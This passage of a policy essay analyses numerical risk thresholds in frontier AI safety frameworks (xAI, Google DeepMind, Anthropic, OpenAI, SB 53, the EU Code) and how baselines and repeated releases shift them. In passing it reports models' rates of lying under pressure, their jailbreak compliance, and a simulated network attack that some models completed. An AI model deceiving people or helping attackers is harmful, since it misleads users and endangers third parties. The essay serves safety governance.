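xAI's caps applied directly to release. The Google DeepMind and OpenAI entries are triggers for further safeguards, so a model that crosses one may still be released if the developer judges that its safeguards reduce the risk enough.

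### xAI's caps

Under the December 2025 framework, xAI could deploy a model if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry in an internal test. The model also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that pressures models to lie.

The first cap guarantees that most dangerous questions go unanswered, but it guarantees little against a persistent attacker. If a model answers 5% of restricted questions, and each rewording has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker needs 14 attempts for a better than even chance of getting an answer. The second cap permits a model that lies 49% of the time under pressure.

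Neither cap refers to a baseline, so a new model can have a higher rate than an earlier one and still meet the cap. The table gives an example from xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, comparing the share of bad answers from Grok 4.6 and its predecessor.

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Change in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty under pressure | 0.67% | 1.90% | +1.23 | 2.8 |
| Giving in to a user's wrong answer | 0.01% | 0.04% | +0.03 | 4 |
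| Failures on self-harm prompts | 0.50% | 0.84% | +0.34 | 1.7 |
| Compliance on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests | 1.5% | 3.9% | +2.4 | 2.6 |
| Compliance with standard jailbreaks | 0.73% | 0.04% | −0.69 | 0.05 |

All of these rates are below 1 in 20. The new model would fail an additive limit of one percentage point on dishonesty and StrongREJECT, and it would fail a multiplicative limit of 1.5 on everything except standard jailbreaks. Some of the increases may be due to chance. A rate of 0.01% is one answer in 10,000, so the fourfold rise in the second row comes from a few answers unless the test was much larger than that. Grok 4.6 also improved where the stakes are highest. It refused all the dangerous biology and chemistry requests in xAI's tests, while Grok 4.5 refused 97.9% of the biology requests and 96.7% of the chemistry requests.

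The dishonesty figures come from a version of MASK that no longer counts obvious role-play as lying, so xAI could not have compared 1.90% with an older model's published score. It instead reported both models' scores on the new version.

The June 2026 framework drops both caps. xAI now releases a model if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin of unstated size. Anterola and colleagues point out that California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, penalises a developer for failing to follow its own framework, but not for missing a common standard. Dropping the caps makes such a failure harder to prove, because an outsider could show that a developer broke a published cap of 1 in 20 but would struggle to show that a risk was not "acceptable".

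### Google DeepMind's additional expected harm

A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". A footnote defines "additional" as relative to a baseline without generative AI, so the threshold is an additive limit on expected loss.

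Google DeepMind gives no value for the margin, and the phrase can be read in two ways. If a model adds one in a million to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10 million people, the expected harm rises by ten deaths a year. That may not be enough if the expected harm itself has to be severe, but the model has crossed the threshold if any increase in the expected harm from severe attacks counts.

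A near-zero baseline is less of a problem here than for a limit on the harm rate. Biological attacks are so rare that the expected harm without AI is small, and almost all the expected harm that a model enables counts as additional. Expected harm already accounts for severity, so the developer does not need a separate margin for each size of harm. But as with any heavy-tailed loss, the average is hard to estimate because it depends on events nobody has observed.

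Once a model crosses the threshold, Google DeepMind uses a different comparison to decide on release. It asks whether its safeguards have reduced "the increase in likelihood of harm from the proposed external deployment" to an acceptable level. It measures that increase against a world that already contains other AI models, so it considers a release less likely to add much risk if another company's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. A model can therefore pass even if it is dangerous compared with a world without AI.

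The April 2026 version also added a lower set of thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. These are not numerical either.

### Anthropic's uplift trials

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task by comparing participants assigned to work with the model and participants assigned to work without it. *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet, and the other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Each group had eight to ten people.

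The control group's plans scored 25% on average and the Claude Opus 4 group's plans scored 63%, a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic had estimated that the risk would be acceptable at a ratio of up to 2.8, assuming that the control group scored 25% and that scores corresponded to real-world chances of success. The result was below but close to that limit, and Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards as a precaution.

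The ratio depends heavily on the control group. If those eight to ten people had scored 20% instead of 25%, the same 63% would have given a ratio of 3.15, above the limit. If the control score were near zero, a few lucky participants could change the ratio enormously, and if it were zero, the ratio would be undefined. Non-inferiority trials have the same problem even with hundreds of patients in each group.

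A high control score creates the opposite problem. No group can score above 100%, so once the control group scores more than 36%, the ratio cannot exceed 2.8 even if the other group's plans are perfect. The control score could rise that high without any change in the model, for example if ordinary search engines became better at answering such questions.

A ratio of scores may also differ from the ratio of successful attacks. Anterola and colleagues model a biological attack as six stages, all of which have to succeed, and multiply their probabilities. If a chatbot raised the chance of success at every stage from 25% to 63%, the chance of completing all six would rise from 1 in 4,096 to about 1 in 16, a 256-fold increase. If it raised the chance by that much at only two stages, the increase would be about sixfold. The second case is more realistic, because several stages depend more on materials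 and laboratory skill than on information.

Anthropic's current policy no longer says in advance which test results would show that a model has crossed a threshold. Anterola and colleagues report that version 3.2 leaves this decision to each model's system card. In the card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic says even the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons is hard to judge with confidence. The higher threshold, read literally, would already cover many existing models, so Anthropic expects to revise its wording. A policy without a fixed ratio avoids the problems of small control groups, but outsiders cannot tell in advance which results would stop a release.

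### The legal marks of 50 people and $1 billion

SB 53 gives companies a common definition of catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law covers certain kinds of incidents, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or expert-level help with a biological weapon.

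These marks set a size of loss but not an acceptable probability of exceeding it. In a quantile limit, Pr(L > ℓ) ≤ α, they give ℓ but not α. The law requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material", which could mean a chance of one in a hundred or one in a million. Two developers could both use the $1 billion mark and accept chances that differ by a factor of 10,000.

Policies also set different thresholds for the size of harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, uses 50 deaths or $1 billion. Its *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. How much this difference matters depends on the tail of the loss distribution. With a tail exponent of 1.24, one of the estimates for cybercrime, a loss above $100 billion is about 300 times rarer than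 one above $1 billion. With an exponent of 0.7, it is only 25 times rarer, so a policy that covers only the larger losses leaves out fewer disasters than its higher threshold suggests.

### A common threshold for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues tried to translate companies' different wordings into one unit so that an auditor could compare them. They proposed common minimum thresholds that a company could tighten but not loosen.

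For misuse, they estimate the expected harm from each type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the average harm per success. They then subtract the harm that would occur without AI and add up the differences:

additional harm = sum over attack types of (N1 × P1 × h1 − N0 × P0 × h0)

N is the number of attempts, P the chance of success and h the harm per success, each marked 1 for a world with the AI model and 0 for a world without it. Another factor adjusts for how the developer releases the model. It is 1 for public access through an interface, less than 1 for access restricted to vetted users, and possibly more than 1 if anyone can download the model.

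The calculation gives about $68 billion of additional harm a year for public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. To bring this below $1 billion, restrictions would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion only as a reference point, because the law's figure applies to a single incident and theirs is a yearly total, mostly from small crimes.

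Whether the model passes depends on the form of the limit. They estimate that cybercrime without AI causes $500 billion of harm a year, so $68 billion is an increase of about 14%. A multiplicative limit of 1.5 on all cybercrime would allow an extra $250 billion, and the model would pass easily. Biological attacks have a baseline close to zero, so the same ratio would allow almost no extra harm. A company that used one ratio for both risks would be very lax about cybercrime and very strict about biological weapons.

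The additive limit is hard to check when the baseline is this high. An extra $1 billion is 0.2% of the $500 billion baseline, which has a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Nobody could detect that increase in yearly crime figures, so it has to be estimated from a model of how attacks work.

Anterola and colleagues warn that the inputs to that model are their own illustrative assumptions. They have no measurements of how well access restrictions keep criminals out, and they count no benefit from defenders' use of AI. About $50 billion of the estimate comes from phishing and other common crimes, where they believe AI defences are most mature. Without those crimes, the estimate would still be $18 billion. They make a strong claim only about public access, where the total exceeds $1 billion even with the lowest baseline figure. They offer no threshold for biological weapons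 because they consider the evidence too thin.

### Any success at all

The proposed trigger for cyberattacks uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company network rather than these dollar estimates. A model triggers stronger safeguards if its rate of completing the whole attack is distinguishable from zero over a preset number of attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. No model before 2026 had completed the attack. GPT-5.5 then did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

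This is an absolute cap of zero. With it, companies don't have to choose a ratio to a baseline of zero or defend a particular number such as 5%. It also gives every company the same trigger. GPT-5.5 met OpenAI's "High" threshold for cybersecurity, which led to additional safeguards. Mythos Preview completed the attack more often, but Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold. It restricted access to the model anyway.

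Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of an exact (Clopper-Pearson) confidence interval to be above zero, to stop one lucky attempt from deciding the result. But the lower end is above zero whenever at least one attempt succeeds, however many fail, so the rule is still the same as triggering safeguards at the first success. With 1 success in 10 attempts, for example, the lower end is about 0.25% at 95% confidence.

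A single success triggers the rule, so the rule becomes stricter as the number of attempts grows. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 40% chance of triggering it in 10 attempts and a 99.4% chance in 100. If all 10 attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. A rule shared by all companies would have to fix the number of attempts, because otherwise the company that tested least would be the least likely to trigger it. The token budget also matters, because models got further with more tokens, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails at 100 million tokens might therefore succeed with more.

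### Thresholds for the speed of AI research

For AI that speeds up AI research, Anterola and colleagues use the rate of progress instead of expected harm, since faster research could worsen many risks. Their procedure is to measure AI progress, establish the past trend, and check whether a new model breaks it.

Google DeepMind's threshold is similar and applies when AI has helped make progress substantially faster than its historical rate. OpenAI's is more specific. Under one of its definitions, a model reaches the "Critical" level if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

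A ratio works well here because the baseline is far from zero. Progress in 2024 was fast enough to measure, and five times that pace means roughly the same thing to everyone. But the baseline has to stay fixed, as OpenAI's does because it is tied to a single year. If researchers refitted the trend after every release, an acceleration of 10% each time might never look like a break from the trend, even though research would pass five times its original speed after 17 releases.

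### Which baseline to use

The choice of baseline can change a verdict even when the threshold's form and number stay the same. In the example below, a novice who uses the candidate has a 10 in 10,000 chance of completing a dangerous task.

| Baseline | Chance per 10,000 attempts | Candidate's multiple of the baseline | Change in successes per 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 10 | +9 |
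| Tools of a fixed past year | 2 | 5 | +8 |
| Developer's previous model | 9 | 1.1 | +1 |
| Competitor's model | 20 | 0.5 | −10 |

A multiplicative limit of 1.5 rejects the candidate under the first two baselines and approves it under the other two.

Comparing today's risk with the risk without AI measures all the risk that AI has added. This is the right comparison for asking whether society is becoming less safe, but it is little help in judging what one company would achieve by holding back one model. It's also getting harder to test, because a control group would have to work without AI tools that are now part of ordinary software.

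A baseline set in a fixed past year has much the same strengths, and the developer can describe it exactly. OpenAI measures how much its models help with biological and chemical weapons against a baseline of unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. This baseline cannot change, but it goes out of date. If DNA suppliers screened orders more strictly than they did in 2021, an attack might be harder overall even with AI's help, and a comparison of tools alone would not show that.

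The previous model is the easiest baseline to measure, since the developer can run both models on the same prompts. The comparison also shows how the update will change what users experience. The weakness of this baseline is that every increase becomes part of the next one.

Using a competitor's model as the baseline comes closest to measuring what a release changes when people can choose between products, but it lets another company control the developer's tolerance. A developer can also combine baselines, for instance by requiring a candidate to stay within both 1.1 times the previous model and 1.5 times a fixed reference.

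### When a competitor is less careful

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a clause on marginal risk. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It first has to confirm rigorously that this has happened, and it sets three conditions:

- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
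- OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the competitor's, and it must share information that supports this claim.

The first condition is an additive limit without a number, and the third resembles a multiplicative limit with R just below 1. The third would be weak on its own. Suppose a competitor's model helps with a successful attack once per million uses, and OpenAI's model does so 0.9 times per million but is used ten times as often. OpenAI would meet the third condition while adding nine times as much harm as the competitor, which only the first condition could rule out.

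When no competitor has a comparable model, the baseline is close to zero and the clause does not let OpenAI loosen its safeguards, so the first company to reach a dangerous capability has to meet its full standard. The clause allows the most loosening when a competitor has released a very unsafe model. If OpenAI's safeguards fail once in 1,000 attacks and the competitor's fail once in 10, the third condition alone would let OpenAI's failure rate rise almost a hundredfold.

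The main argument for such clauses is that a safeguard achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Google DeepMind makes this point about its own framework, which it expects to reduce risk effectively only if all relevant companies provide similar protection. Safeguards also have drawbacks, such as refusing legitimate researchers. If a free model already answers the same questions, a safeguard may have these drawbacks without preventing any attacks.

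That argument works only if attackers would switch. Some won't know about the other model, or will find it harder to use. Even if they would all switch, judging each company separately can hide the total harm. Suppose 100 attacks a year happen if at least one of two companies offers an unprotected model, and none happen if neither does. Once both models are available, withdrawing just one would prevent no attacks, so each company can correctly put its marginal risk at zero even though the two together are responsible for 100 attacks a year.

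Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry. OpenAI's third condition partly guards against this. If every company had to stay more protective than the one it pointed to, two companies could not keep lowering their safeguards by pointing to each other. Both could still drop to just above the level of the least careful company, which may have no such rule. Google DeepMind also takes competitors' models into account, but its framework does not require it to announce this or to stay stricter than its competitors.

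A competitor's safeguards are also hard to measure from outside. A company under commercial pressure has a reason to interpret unclear evidence as showing that its rival is worse. The requirement to publish supporting information makes such a biased interpretation harder, provided that outsiders can check the information.

### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" rule

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, does not require independent outside experts to evaluate a model for a particular risk if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" when compared with a reference model. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, the model must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight capability benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer must also have no reason to expect new ways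 in which the model could cause the harm in question, and must know of no other difference, for example in architecture or safeguards, that could be expected to raise the risk.

The tolerance is close to zero, as in the GAMAB principle for European transport, so the rule does not become loose when the baseline is low. But the rule compares capabilities, and a benchmark can't measure differences outside its range. Two models that fail every task get the same score, though one may be much closer to succeeding, and a stronger model can look the same as a weaker one when both solve nearly every task, as on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, where the best models reach about 93%.

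Developers cannot easily use the rule to copy a careless competitor, because it requires detailed knowledge of the reference model, which they have for their own models but rarely for a competitor's closed one. The reference model must also normally have passed a full risk assessment. This makes it harder to build a long chain of models that each qualify only by comparison with the last.

The rule saves work on minor updates, where repeating every test would add little. The argument against it is that outside experts might have found a difference the developer did not know about.

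### Twenty small increases

How fast the "boiling frog" dynamic raises the harm rate depends on the form of the limit. If every release may cause harm 10% more often than the last, twenty releases can multiply the harm rate by

1.1^20 = 6.7.

If every release may instead add δ, twenty releases can add 20δ. The table shows the results for the service with 10 million conversations a week when δ = 0.001. It also shows the most harm allowed if the developer compares every release with the original model.

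| Limit | Starting from 10 harms a week | Starting from 500,000 harms a week |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of 1.1 to the previous model | 67 | 3.4 million |
| Margin of 0.001 above the previous model | 200,010 | 700,000 |
| Ratio of 1.1 to the original model | 11 | 550,000 |
| Margin of 0.001 above the original model | 10,010 | 510,000 |

At the low starting rate, drift under the ratio adds 57 harms a week, while drift under the margin adds 200,000. At the high starting rate, the ratio is more dangerous because drift under it would raise the rate of harm from one conversation in 20 to one in three.

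Repetition also changes which limit is stricter. For a single release, a ratio of 1.1 and a margin of 0.001 allow the same increase when the harm rate is 0.01. Over twenty releases, they allow the same increase when the starting rate is 0.02 / 5.73, or about 0.0035. A developer who chose the ratio at a starting rate of 0.005 because it was stricter for one release would have the looser limit over twenty.

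An absolute cap stays the same from one release to the next, but it may let the rate of bad behavior rise for several releases before the cap is reached. Dishonesty under pressure rose 2.8-fold from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6. If each of the next three releases raised it by the same factor, it would go from 1.9% to about 43%, still below a cap of 1 in 2.

If a developer divides a 10% allowance among twenty releases, each release can add only about 0.5%. Certifying a ratio of about 1.005 takes about 400 times as much testing as certifying a ratio of 1.1. When harms are rare, the developer would need about 546,000 harms in the test of each model. Comparing every release with the original model instead takes far less testing, but the developer has to keep that model available and run it again whenever the tests change.

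A fixed reference does not protect later improvements. If the tenth model cuts the harm rate by 90%, the eleventh could lose the whole gain and still pass. The developer could prevent this by lowering the reference whenever a model does better, but then a measurement that is low by chance would make the limit too strict. Suppose twenty models are equally safe, and each measurement has a standard error of 10%. The lowest measurement will be about 19% below the true rate on average. A limit of 1.1 times that figure is about 0.89 times the true rate, so it would reject another equally safe model. Retesting a model before making it the new reference avoids most of this error.

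Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company decides when to repeat its capability tests by comparing a new model version with the last version that went through a full assessment, even if it has released others since. Because the baseline doesn't reset with each release, small gains in capability add up until they are large enough to require a new assessment.
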